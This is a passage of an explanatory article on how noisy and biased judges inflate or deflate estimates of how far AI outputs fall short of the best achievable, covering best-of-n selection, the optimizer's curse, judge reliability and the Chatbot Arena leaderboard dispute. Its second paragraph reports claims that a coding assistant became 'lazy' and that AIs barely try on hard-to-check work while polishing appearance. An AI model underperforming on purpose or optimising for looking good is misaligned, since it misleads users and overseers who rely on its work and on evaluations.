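# How noisy judges distort estimates of how far AI outputs fall short of the best achievable

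## What it means for an output to fall short, and who judges it

The shortfall of an AI output is the true quality of the best achievable output minus the true quality of the output the system gave. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a lease. The chatbot is run four times on the same request, and its summaries have true qualities of 6, 4, 8 and 6 on a ten-point scale. The user receives the first. The shortfall is 2 points if "best achievable" means the best of these four, 4 points if it means a perfect 10, and 1 point if it means the summary a competent lawyer would have written, assuming that summary deserves a 7. Nobody sees these true values, so a person or a program has to score the summaries. Every score contains some error, and the errors carry over into the estimated shortfall.

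Developers use such estimates to decide whether a system is near its ceiling. A large gap between the usual output and the best of several suggests that drawing more samples and choosing among them would help, or that further training could make the rare good output common. The gap is also evidence of whether a model is doing less than it can. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, audited nearly 7,000 sessions of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and concluded that it had become "lazy". Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. The same month, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that AIs seem to barely try on work that is very hard to check, and that the appearance of their outputs is improving faster than the quality. If he is right,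 a judge who relies on appearance will underestimate the shortfall on those tasks.

### Best compared with what

A perfect score is the simplest reference point, and often the natural one for a task with a right answer, but the system may be unable to reach it. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) show that as a model draws more samples, the score of the best one approaches a ceiling that can be below 100%. More sampling doesn't help with a problem if the model never proposes the right answer to it.

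The best of n outputs from the same system is closer to what that system could have done. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that uses hidden tests to check repairs. A single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks. At least one of eight attempts was correct on 79.0% of them. A selector that used model calls to reject weak candidates and compare the rest, without seeing the hidden tests, chose a correct repair on 76.4%.

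| Output given | Points below a perfect score | Points below the best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (67.0% solved) | 33.0 | 12.0 |
| The selector's choice (76.4% solved) | 23.6 | 2.6 |

The selector's recovery, meaning the share of the gain from perfect selection that it achieved, was therefore 9.4 points out of 12, or 78.3%.

The choice of eight attempts is arbitrary. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10%, this is 10% for one attempt, 57% for eight and 99.5% for fifty. The measured shortfall therefore grows from zero to nearly 90 points, even though the system and its typical answer stay the same. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that the share of problems solved at least once keeps rising towards the share the model can ever solve, while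 a majority vote among the samples settles within a few dozen draws. *ScaleDiag* (2026) found a similar difference in a task where models must locate items on a computer screen. The best of eight samples beat the standard single output by 5.1 to 11.0 points across four models, but choosing the most central of the eight changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 points.

So "optimal" has no fixed value until the evaluator states the reference point, the sampling budget, and what else may vary. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) defines the ceiling as the best score reachable by changing only the text given to the model, with the weights and sampling settings fixed. That ceiling is generally unobservable. Finding a better prompt proves that there was at least that much room for improvement, but doesn't show how much more there is.

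An expert's output is a third possible standard. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gave models work tasks from 44 occupations that took a professional seven hours on average, and had other professionals compare the results blind with an expert's. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, won or tied 47.6% of the time, and newer models have since passed 50%. An expert's output is therefore not the best achievable, and a shortfall measured against it can be negative. Patwardhan and colleagues expected this and suggested replacing the human baseline with stronger models over time. A win rate also measures only how often one output beats another, not by how much.

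### Who does the judging

Human raters are the usual standard for open-ended work, but they are slow. Each comparison in GDPval's public set took an expert over an hour on average, and two experts still agreed only 71% of the time. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) attributes such disagreement to raters' different understandings of the scale, their different tastes and standards, and temporary influences such as the time of day.

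Developers train a reward model on human preferences to give an output a numerical score. It takes little enough compute to run on every candidate, so systems often use it for best-of-n selection, drawing n outputs for a prompt and returning the one it scores highest. Bay and Yearick classify it as a proxy for the truth, one that a wrong answer can still satisfy. With fixed weights and settings, it gives the same text the same score every time, so averaging repeated runs does not reduce its error.

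An AI judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare outputs. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used one in place of GDPval's experts. Three small models from different companies agreed with one another on 72.3% to 77.2% of comparisons, and the one chosen as judge matched human experts on 23 of 32, or 71.9%. With so few comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Agreement with experts is also a weak guide to accuracy when the experts agree with one another only 71% of the time, since a judge could match them on their mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the share of answers an imperfect AI judge marks correct generally differs from the share that are correct.

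Verifiers are programs that check outputs by a fixed rule, such as a test suite for code, an answer key for arithmetic or a proof checker for mathematics. Bay and Yearick note that only a few domains have a verifier that is both sound and general. A finite test suite can pass a program that fails on an untested case, and it will normally pass that program every time.

### Quality, bias and noise

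The errors of all these judges fit one simple model:

score = true quality + judge bias + judge noise

Judge noise is random error that differs between repeated or independent judgements, while judge bias is systematic error that repeats. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI judges, treating each comparison as a measurement of quality distorted by the evaluator's bias and by randomness in the model's output. The distinction comes from classical test theory, the statistics of school and psychological tests, which Truong and Koyejo (2025) apply to AI in *AI Measurement Science*. They assume that noise averages zero and is unrelated to both the true score and the noise on other occasions.

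Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gives a clear example of bias. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers, each with a ten-item checklist, so that the correct marking was known in advance, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them. On the 180 answers where it returned usable verdicts, the judge accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were absent from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those present. Its totals were 0.46 items too high on average, a larger error in one direction than random error centred on zero would produce.

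Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality:

reliability = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

The four lease summaries, at 6, 4, 8 and 6, have a mean of 6 and a variance of 2. If a judge's noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, its variance is also 1, and the reliability of the judge's scores is 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or 0.67. Averaging four independent judgements of each summary cuts the noise variance to 0.25 and raises reliability to 2 ÷ (2 + 0.25), or 0.89. Cumlin shows that even a perfect predictor of quality can correlate with noisy ratings only up to the square root of their reliability, which is 0.82 when reliability is 0.67.

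Evaluators estimate reliability from repeated ratings. Cumlin's method takes the variance of the items' average ratings and subtracts the part that disagreement among raters alone would produce. When scores were averaged over half of the raters in each dataset, their reliability was about 0.80 for one collection of speech clips and 0.26 for another.

Such figures depend on the outputs as well as the judge. If the four summaries had been worth 6, 5.5, 6.5 and 6, the same judge with the same noise would have had a reliability of 0.11. Zhu demonstrated the effect in a simulation that held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality. A standard reliability coefficient moved from 0.01 to 0.68. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reasonably explains a reliability of 0.7 as 70% real quality differences and 30%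 measurement error, but it follows a common reading in treating a low value as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that the value depends partly on which outputs the judge scored. This matters particularly for shortfall, because several answers from one system to one prompt tend to be alike, and a judge that is reliable across a varied benchmark may be close to useless at telling them apart.

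When two responses are close in quality, the noise in a judge's score can be larger than the gap between them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models each score the same pairs of good responses to 29 tasks 50 times. Their reliabilities were 0.58 and 0.77. The noise in a single score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points out of ten, while the average gap between the two responses was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

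A highly reliable judge can still be biased. Truong and Koyejo define the true score as the average over endless repetitions, which includes any bias the judge repeats. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 AI judges and 541,000 judgements, found that judges with consistent verdicts across repetitions often had a severe position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.

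### Averages and maxima

Noise mostly cancels over many prompts. If an evaluator scores one output on each of 1,000 prompts, and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the noise in the average has a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

Picking the highest score undoes this, because the top score tends to belong to an output whose noise raised its score. Suppose all four lease summaries were truly worth 6 and the judge's noise were +1 or −1 with equal chance. The highest score would be 7 unless all four drew −1, which happens one time in sixteen, so it would average 6.875. An evaluator who took that as the value of the best summary would report a shortfall of 0.875 points where there was none. Repeating the exercise on 1,000 prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

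Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with simulated robots in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* From the same starting point, they tried 16 candidate movements, let the robot carry on after each, and recorded whether it completed its task. The noise came from chance events after the movement, but it inflates the estimate in the same way as a judge's errors. Taking the best outcome in a single round of trials suggested that perfect selection would add 10.2 percentage points to the success rate. When Gao and colleagues chose the movement using three rounds and scored it on a fresh fourth, the gain was 0.9 points. As they added candidates, the single-round estimate kept rising, while the gain on the fresh round stayed near zero. Three pass-or-fail results are too few to choose the best movement reliably, so 0.9 is somewhat low as an estimate of what perfect selection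 would add. On another benchmark, with 17 rounds per candidate, they estimated that between 24% and 66% of the apparent gain was real for three robot models.

A biased judge that adds half a point to every score makes both the average and the maximum half a point too high. This error cancels when the evaluator subtracts one of the judge's scores from another, but when the evaluator subtracts a score from a perfect 10, the shortfall comes out half a point too small. Subtraction doesn't reliably remove bias that varies from output to output. Suppose the judge adds 2 points for polish, and the summary the user received is the only polished one of the four. Its true score of 6 becomes an 8, which ties with the best of the four, so the measured shortfall is zero when the real one is 2.

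## The theory of picking the best of several scored outputs

Suppose three options are all truly worth zero, and an evaluator's estimate of each has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, because it is the one that the noise raised most. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, used this example to explain why people who choose the project with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. The winner's curse in auctions is closely related, since the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated what the item is worth. Gelman (2026) stresses in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* that the choice itself may be perfectly sensible, and the mistake is to believe the winning estimate.

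Real differences between the options weaken the effect, because noise then determines fewer of the choices. If the three options are spaced one standard deviation of the noise apart, the evaluator picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original disappointment figures, 0.22 and 0.05, were much too low because of a simulation error.

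Disappointment is the gap between the winner's score and its true quality. To measure shortfall, an evaluator needs the true quality of the best output, which the judge may not have picked. The two comparisons agree when all the outputs are equally good, but otherwise the evaluator has to treat them separately.

### Why the two estimates err in opposite directions

An evaluator with a set of scored outputs can estimate the quality of the best one in two simple ways. The maximum estimate is the top score. The split estimate uses one set of judgements to choose an output and an independent set to score it. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that if the judgements are unbiased, then on average the maximum estimate is never too low and the split estimate is never too high.

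Suppose a judge scores the same outputs many times. The scores of the truly best output average out to its true quality. In each round, the top score is either that output's score or a higher score given to another output. So the top score averages at least the best output's true quality, and more unless the best output scores highest every time.

In the split estimate, the noise in the valuing judgements is independent of which output the choosing judgements select, so the valuing judgements average to the selected output's true quality. The estimate's average is therefore a mean of the outputs' true qualities, weighted by each output's chance of selection. This mean can't exceed the best output's quality, and it falls below that if any worse output has a chance of being selected. When all the outputs are equally good, the split estimate is exactly right on average. For the four lease summaries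 all worth 6, whose top score averaged 6.875, a fresh judgement of the winner would average 6.

No formula removes both errors in general. Suppose one output is worth 0 and another is worth x. The better of the two is worth 0 when x is negative and x otherwise, so a graph of its value has a corner at x = 0. With normal noise, the average of any estimate the evaluator computes from the scores changes smoothly with x, so its graph can't have that corner. An estimate can therefore be right on average for some sets of outputs, but not for all of them. Van Hasselt credits the proof for two normal distributions to Blumenthal and Cohen (1968).

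The split estimate can also have a larger error than the maximum estimate. Van Hasselt simulated website advertisements with unknown click rates. With 1,000 advertisements, each with a true click rate of 50% and 100 views, the maximum estimate was more than 15 percentage points too high, while the split estimates were unbiased. In a more realistic simulation, the true rates were spread evenly between 2% and 5%, and 300,000 views were divided among the advertisements. With 30 advertisements, the maximum estimate was the most accurate method, and its bias was smaller than that of a split estimate that used almost all the data for choosing. With 3,000, it was the least accurate, because many options were nearly equal and each had little data.

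Several methods aim for a result between the maximum and split estimates. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (Waltz and Okhrin, 2022) averages the scores of all the options that a statistical test can't distinguish from the top one. At one extreme of the test's strictness, this gives the maximum estimate. Moving away from that extreme brings more options into the average and generally lowers the result. The paper also describes a simple way to improve the split estimate, which is to swap the roles of the two sets of judgements and average the two answers. This makes the estimate less variable but doesn't change its bias. van Hasselt recommends computing both a maximum and a split estimate, since close agreement suggests that both are near the truth, but warns against simply averaging them when they disagree.

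### A worked example with sixteen outputs

If true quality and judge noise are both normally distributed, we can calculate the size of each error. Suppose a system produces 16 outputs for each prompt and gives the user one of them at random. The outputs' true qualities vary with a standard deviation of 1, and a judge adds independent noise with the same standard deviation. We want to estimate how far the user's output falls short, on average, of the best of the 16.

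The highest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.766. Since true quality has a standard deviation of 1, the true shortfall, which is the average gap between the best output and an average one, is 1.77.

The scores vary more than the qualities do, with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of 1.414. The highest of 16 scores therefore averages 1.414 × 1.766 = 2.50 above the mean. An evaluator who uses the highest score to estimate the best quality reports a shortfall of 2.50 on average, which is 41% too high.

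Half of the variance in the scores comes from quality, so the judge's reliability is 0.5. When quality and noise are both normally distributed, an output that scores above the mean is, on average, half as far above the mean in quality. The winner's true quality therefore averages 1.25, as does a fresh judgement of it. The split estimate of the shortfall is 29% too low.

The two errors are mirror images. If r is the reliability of the scores that the evaluator uses for choosing, then on average

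maximum estimate = true shortfall ÷ √r

split estimate = true shortfall × √r

so that the product of the two is the square of the truth. Here 2.50 × 1.25 = 3.12, and the square root of 3.12 is 1.77. An evaluator can thus recover the true shortfall without knowing r, but only under strict conditions. Quality and noise must both be normal. The noise must be independent of quality, independent between outputs and equally large for all of them, and the judge must have no bias that varies from output to output. Both estimates must rest on the same amount of judging when they choose the winner. The rule also concerns averages over many prompts, so it can be far off for any single one.

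More ratings bring the two estimates closer together. If the evaluator chooses the winner by averaging four independent ratings of each output, the noise variance falls to 0.25 and the reliability rises to 0.8. The maximum estimate becomes 1.97 and the split estimate 1.58, and their product is still 3.12. The split estimate requires few extra ratings, because only the winner has to be rated again. If the evaluator can't get any more ratings and has to hold back two of the four to estimate the winner's value, the choice is less reliable and the split estimate drops to 1.44.

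Drawing more outputs doesn't reduce these errors. The percentage errors depend only on reliability, and the true shortfall grows with the number of outputs, so the absolute errors grow too. With 100 outputs and one rating each, the true shortfall of an average output is 2.51, but the estimate based on the highest score is 3.55.

The direction of the error also depends on which output the user receives. Noise in the judge's scores exaggerates the shortfall of a random output, but it can hide the shortfall of the judge's top choice. Suppose the system returns that top choice, and its true quality is 1.25 against 1.77 for the best output. Its true shortfall is 0.52, but an evaluator who measures the shortfall with the same scores used to choose the output will report zero, because that output has the highest score.

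### When the judge repeats its mistakes

All this assumes that the valuing judgements make errors independent of those made in picking the winner. Suppose instead that the judge's error still has a variance of 1, but half of it is noise and half is a bias that varies between outputs and repeats whenever the same output is judged, such as a tendency to score long answers higher. The scores still have a variance of 2, so the maximum estimate is still 2.50. Quality and bias account for 1.5 of that variance, and both carry over to the valuing judgements. The split estimate is therefore 2.50 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 1.87, although the winner's true quality is still 1.25.

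The split estimate is now above the true figure of 1.77, so it no longer gives a lower bound. In this example, where the error and the quality have equal variance, this happens when repeated bias exceeds 41% of the error variance. The evaluator can't detect it from the scores, because they still give two estimates on either side of some value.

| Judging | True best | Maximum estimate | Split estimate | True quality of the chosen output |
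|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rating, all error is noise | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Four ratings averaged, all error is noise | 1.77 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| One rating, half the error is repeated bias | 1.77 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited ratings with the same bias | 1.77 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.44 |

With unlimited ratings, the two estimates agree perfectly on a value that is 22% too high. Agreement is therefore reassuring about noise, as van Hasselt advises, but it is no evidence against bias. A reward model with fixed weights is the extreme case because all of its error repeats. In this example, a second run would reproduce the maximum estimate of 2.50 along with its error. Selecting more heavily on scores with such errors leads to the over-optimisation measured in experiments with reward models, and repeated sampling against an imperfect automatic checker has a similar effect.

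The remedy is to score the winner with a different judge. If the second judge is unbiased and its errors are unrelated to the first judge's, the split estimate returns to 1.25 and is a lower bound again. These conditions are hard to meet in practice, since two AI judges trained on similar data may both score long answers too high.

### How large the error can get

Real noise is often not normally distributed. Exam-style scores, for instance, are averages of a few right-or-wrong results. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) worked out how bad the maximum estimate can be when the evaluator knows only how much noise there is. If the scores are unbiased, the top score overstates the best candidate by at most c × √V on average, where V is the sum of the noise variances of all the candidates and the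 constant c depends on how the noise in different candidates' scores is related. Two of the constants below were already known. Viakhirev and colleagues proved the other two, for independent noise and for noise that is never negatively correlated, and checked all their proofs by computer in the language Lean. The right-hand column applies the formulas to 16 outputs whose scores each have noise with a standard deviation of 1, so √V = 4.

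| Relation between the noise in different candidates' scores | Constant c for n candidates | Largest average overstatement for 16 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Any relation at all | √((n − 1)/n) | 3.87 |
| No pair negatively correlated | (n − 1)/n | 3.75 |
| Independent | √((n − 1)/(2n)) | 2.74 |
| Independent, with the same distribution for all | (n − 1)/√(n(2n − 1)) | 2.69 |

These bounds are sharp: some pattern of noise reaches each one or comes arbitrarily close to it. For comparison, independent normal noise on 16 equally good outputs produces an overstatement of 1.77, and the overstatement was 0.73 in the worked example, where the outputs differ in quality. The same constants limit how far the split estimate can fall below the truth, if V refers to the scores used for choosing. This settles a bound that van Hasselt conjectured but proved only for two options.

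A pattern of noise that reaches the limit for independent scores is odd, with no noise in one candidate's score and very unequal amounts in the others. Viakhirev and colleagues therefore measured how close ordinary evaluations come to the limit in 448 selection pipelines. Some pipelines chose among eight ways of running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on four benchmarks, with different prompts and sampling settings. The rest chose among small classifiers for handwritten digits, tumours and wines. In each pipeline they treated a candidate's accuracy on the full set of questions as its true quality, then drew small samples of questions 20,000 times and recorded the scores. The noise came from which questions were drawn and not from a human or AI judge, but picking the highest score favours overrated candidates in either case.

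They compared two designs at the same total cost. Either all candidates answered the same questions, or the evaluator divided the budget and gave each candidate a separate sample. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with eight candidates and a budget of 64 questions, the results were:

| Design | Top score minus true accuracy of the best candidate | Ceiling on the largest noise | True accuracy lost by choosing the wrong candidate |
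|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates answer the same 64 questions | 3.1 points | 14.9 points | 0.4 points |
| Each candidate answers its own 8 questions | 18.9 points | 31.8 points | 2.5 points |

Separate samples of questions do worse for two reasons. Each score rests on an eighth as many questions, and one candidate may draw an easy set while another draws a hard one. When they all answer the same questions, an easy set raises every score and has little effect on which candidate wins. Across the pipelines, separate questions typically produced about five times as much overstatement, and the shared design did better in all 220 comparisons that were precise enough to tell the two designs apart. The same reasoning favours having one rater score all the outputs for a prompt, rather than a different rater for each, because a generous rater who scores them all raises every score.

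The ceilings are loose. The theorem limits the average of the largest noise among the candidates, and this average was typically 75% of its ceiling with separate questions and 37% with shared ones. The actual overstatement was even smaller because the candidates really differed. An evaluator can use the ceiling to show that a reported gain is too large for noise to explain, but a gain below it may still be real.

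The experiment also tests the normal model behind the worked example. On MMLU-Pro with separate questions, normal noise with the same variances and correlations would have produced an overstatement of 19.0 points, close to the 18.9 observed. The normal model was much less accurate for candidates near the top of the scale. In three pools where every candidate was more than 95% accurate, it predicted an overstatement of nearly 8 points, but the true figure was between 2.1 and 2.4 because scores can't exceed 100%. Normal formulas may therefore greatly exaggerate the problem on a benchmark that is nearly solved. The language-model pools all used a single small model, and nobody has repeated the measurement on pools that mix strong and weak models.

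### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse is a Bayesian adjustment, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The evaluator begins with an expectation about how good outputs generally are and lets each score move that expectation only as far as the score deserves. In the normal case this pulls every score towards the mean:

adjusted score = mean quality + reliability × (score − mean quality)

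A score shrinks more when reliability is lower. For the original four lease summaries, where reliability was 0.67, a score of 8 shrinks to 7.3. For the four nearly equal summaries, where reliability was 0.11, it shrinks to 6.2.

In the example of 16 outputs, shrinkage reduces the top score of 2.50 to 1.25, which is the winner's true quality on average. This removes the disappointment, but 1.25 is still not the quality of the best output, because the judge may have rejected a better one. To estimate the best output's quality, the evaluator can work out a range of plausible qualities for each output, draw one value from each range, record the highest, and average over many repetitions. If the assumptions hold, this estimate averages 1.77. A shortcut under the same assumptions is to multiply the top score by the square root of the reliability.

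The correction therefore requires the average quality of the outputs, how much they vary in quality, and how noisy each score is. The variation is the hard part, because it must be measured among outputs for the same prompt. Suppose an evaluator takes a reliability of 0.8 from a varied benchmark when the figure for answers to a single prompt is 0.5. The shortcut then gives 2.23, which is still 26% too high. With enough prompts and repeated ratings, the evaluator can estimate the variation from the data. Gelman's post describes how Rogard, Lu and Gelman did this in 2007 for a problem with the same structure, where someone picks the better option in each of many situations and then averages the results. They tried a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the typical spread from all the situations together, and the parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from a fitted model to estimate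 the error.

A poor starting assumption can make the Bayesian answer worse than the raw maximum. van Hasselt gives an example with two options that each succeed half the time, and two trials of each. The better observed success rate averages 0.656, although the true rate is 0.5. A Bayesian who initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely gets 0.658 on average. This seemingly neutral assumption implies, before any trials, that the better of two options will succeed 67% of the time on average.

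If some scores are noisier than others, the adjustment can also change which output wins. An output that scores 3 above the mean with a reliability of 0.5 has an adjusted score of 1.5, while one that scores 2 above the mean with a reliability of 0.8 has 1.6, so the second wins. Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* that when noise levels differ, picking the highest raw score can be arbitrarily worse than the best possible rule, and so can picking the highest score after subtracting a fixed multiple of each score's noise. They also found a simple threshold rule that gets a constant share of the reward available to someone with perfect knowledge, provided that not too many options are extremely noisy.

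Like the split estimate, shrinkage can't remove bias that a judge repeats every time it scores an output. When half of the judge's error was repeated bias, two sets of its scores correlated at 0.75. An evaluator who used that correlation as the reliability would shrink the top score to 1.87, the same wrong answer as before. Repeated ratings from one judge can't separate its bias from quality, so the evaluator needs outside evidence of the outputs' true quality.

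### Privately tested models on a public leaderboard

These distinctions matter in practice, as shown by a dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public website where people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten-to-one odds of winning a direct comparison between them. The candidates here are models instead of single outputs, and the voters are the judge.

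Developers could test unreleased versions on the site anonymously and later publish only one of them. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,900 pairings from the site and prompted the anonymous models to name their developers. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. According to the abstract of the conference version, the model Meta then released ranked second. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. LMArena, which ran the site, reported in *Celebrating Community Impact* that it had hosted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

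Singh and colleagues proved that the highest of several identically distributed noisy scores is higher on average than a single score, which is another instance of the upward bias of the maximum estimate. They also tested this on the site by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena answered that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer exploits ordinary noise by publishing the higher score.

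The sharper disagreement was about the size of the effect. A simulation by Singh and colleagues suggested that testing 20 versions would raise the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten. LMArena put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objected that the simulation mixed real differences between versions with the noise in their scores.

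Most of the disagreement disappears once these are separated. With 3,000 votes, the noise in a score has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. For 50 identical versions, Singh and colleagues calculated an overstatement of 17.7 points, using an approximation that gives too high a figure for this number of versions. The exact figure for normal noise is about 14, not far from LMArena's 11. If the versions truly differ, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 scores will be about 47 points above the average version. About 43 of those points reflect a better model, and about 4 come from noise.

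LMArena argues that part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find their best version. This is a fair defence of the 43 points when the developer releases that version. It is a weaker defence of the ranking as a comparison between companies if one picked from 27 versions and another submitted its only one. Singh and colleagues also note that nothing guaranteed that customers could use the version on the leaderboard. If they couldn't, even the real part of the gain would belong to a different product from the one they were using.

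LMArena addressed the noise with a form of split estimate. Under its May 2025 policy, if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score stayed "provisional" until it had received 2,000 fresh votes. By April 2026 the site, now called Arena, was marking any score from pre-release votes as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrived. Fresh votes remove the error completely only if they replace the old ones. If 2,000 fresh votes are averaged with 3,000 old ones, three-fifths of the error remains, or about 9 of the 14 points for 50 identical versions.

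Fresh votes also can't correct for tastes that the voters share, because the new voters will have them too. A developer who tests many versions is selecting for those tastes along with quality. Singh and colleagues offer some evidence that a model can get better at suiting those tastes without improving in quality. When they raised the share of the site's data in a model's training mix from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts scored by an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

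## The theory of right-or-wrong and A-or-B judgements

Many judges mark an answer right or wrong, or choose the better of two answers, instead of giving a score. Random mistakes in these judgements don't necessarily cancel in the average. A noisy score can be too high or too low, but marking a correct answer wrong can only lower a system's measured success rate, and marking a wrong answer correct can only raise it. Unless the two kinds of mistake are equal in number, the measured rate has an error that more prompts won't reduce. Statisticians call this misclassification bias.

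### From true accuracy to the reported success rate

Suppose a system answers 95% of questions correctly. The judge's true positive rate, the share of correct answers it accepts, is 90%. Its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 20%. Out of 1,000 answers, 950 are correct and the judge accepts 855 of them. It also accepts 10 of the 50 wrong ones, so it reports a success rate of 86.5%. In general,

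reported rate = accuracy × true positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

The system's true shortfall from a perfect score is 5 points, but the judge accepts only 86.5% of its answers, so the shortfall looks like 13.5 points, nearly three times its true size. The evaluator could instead have the same judge mark a set of perfect answers and use that score as the reference point. The judge accepts 90% of those answers, so the shortfall looks like 90 − 86.5 = 3.5 points, which is 30% too small.

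Rearranging the formula shows why:

apparent shortfall from 100% = (1 − true positive rate) + J × true shortfall

apparent shortfall from a judged perfect system = J × true shortfall

Here J, known as Youden's J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0.7 for this judge. The judge shrinks every true difference between two systems to 0.7 times its size, provided it makes mistakes at the same rates on both. The comparison with 100% also includes a fixed penalty of 10 points because the judge rejects some correct answers. This penalty distorts the estimate more than the shrinkage does when a system is near the ceiling, and less when it is far below.

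| True accuracy | Judge reports | True shortfall | Apparent shortfall from 100% | Apparent shortfall from a judged perfect system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 95% | 86.5% | 5 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 23.3 |
| 40% | 48% | 60 | 52 | 42 |

The raw figure is right only when accuracy is 66.7%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the general formula for this accuracy, which is the judge's false positive rate divided by the sum of its false positive and false negative rates. Here that is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.1).

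The shrinkage does not change ratios of differences. On the software-repair tasks described earlier, a judge with these error rates would report 66.9% for a single attempt, 73.5% for the selector's choice and 75.3% for the best of eight. The shortfall of a single attempt from the best of eight would shrink from 12.0 points to 8.4, but the selector would still recover 78.3% of it. This holds only if something other than the judge has identified the best attempt, since a judge that searches through eight wrong repairs has eight chances to accept one by mistake.

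Several independent verdicts on each answer help, because a majority vote is wrong less often than a single verdict. With three verdicts per answer, the true positive rate in the example rises to 97.2%, the false positive rate falls to 10.4%, and the reported success rate becomes 92.9%. But a vote can't correct mistakes that the judges share. Goldberg's *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It* gives the example of raters who look for pets in photographs and mostly assume that a chicken can't be one.

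### Choosing the better of two outputs

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons. Suppose the best of several outputs is truly better than the usual one on 80 prompts out of 100, and a judge reverses a quarter of its verdicts at random. It keeps 60 of the 80 wins and turns 5 of the 20 losses into wins, so the measured win rate is 65% instead of 80%. The margin over an even split falls from 30 percentage points to 15. On the Chatbot Arena rating scale described earlier, the gap falls from 241 points to 108. Even an output that was better every time would win only 75% of these comparisons, which corresponds to 191 points, the largest gap such a judge can register.

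Position bias can produce such reversals. If a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in half of all comparisons, and the evaluator randomises the order, a quarter of the verdicts will be wrong.

A judge that favours one system's style errs more often in that system's favour than against it, which can make a losing system appear to win. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with Chatbot Arena users on contests between Claude Opus 4 and three rivals. Users preferred Claude to one rival, Qwen3-235B, 45.1% of the time. In a sample of about 50 of these contests, GPT-4o-mini chose Claude in 70% of those where users had preferred Claude and 56% of the rest. At those rates, it would put Claude's overall win rate at 62%. The much newer GPT-5.2 did little better, with rates of 64% and 50%, which would put Claude's win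 rate at 56%. These error rates are rough because the samples are small and the users' votes are noisy too.

### Working back to the true accuracy

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can run the calculation in reverse. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test:

true accuracy = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

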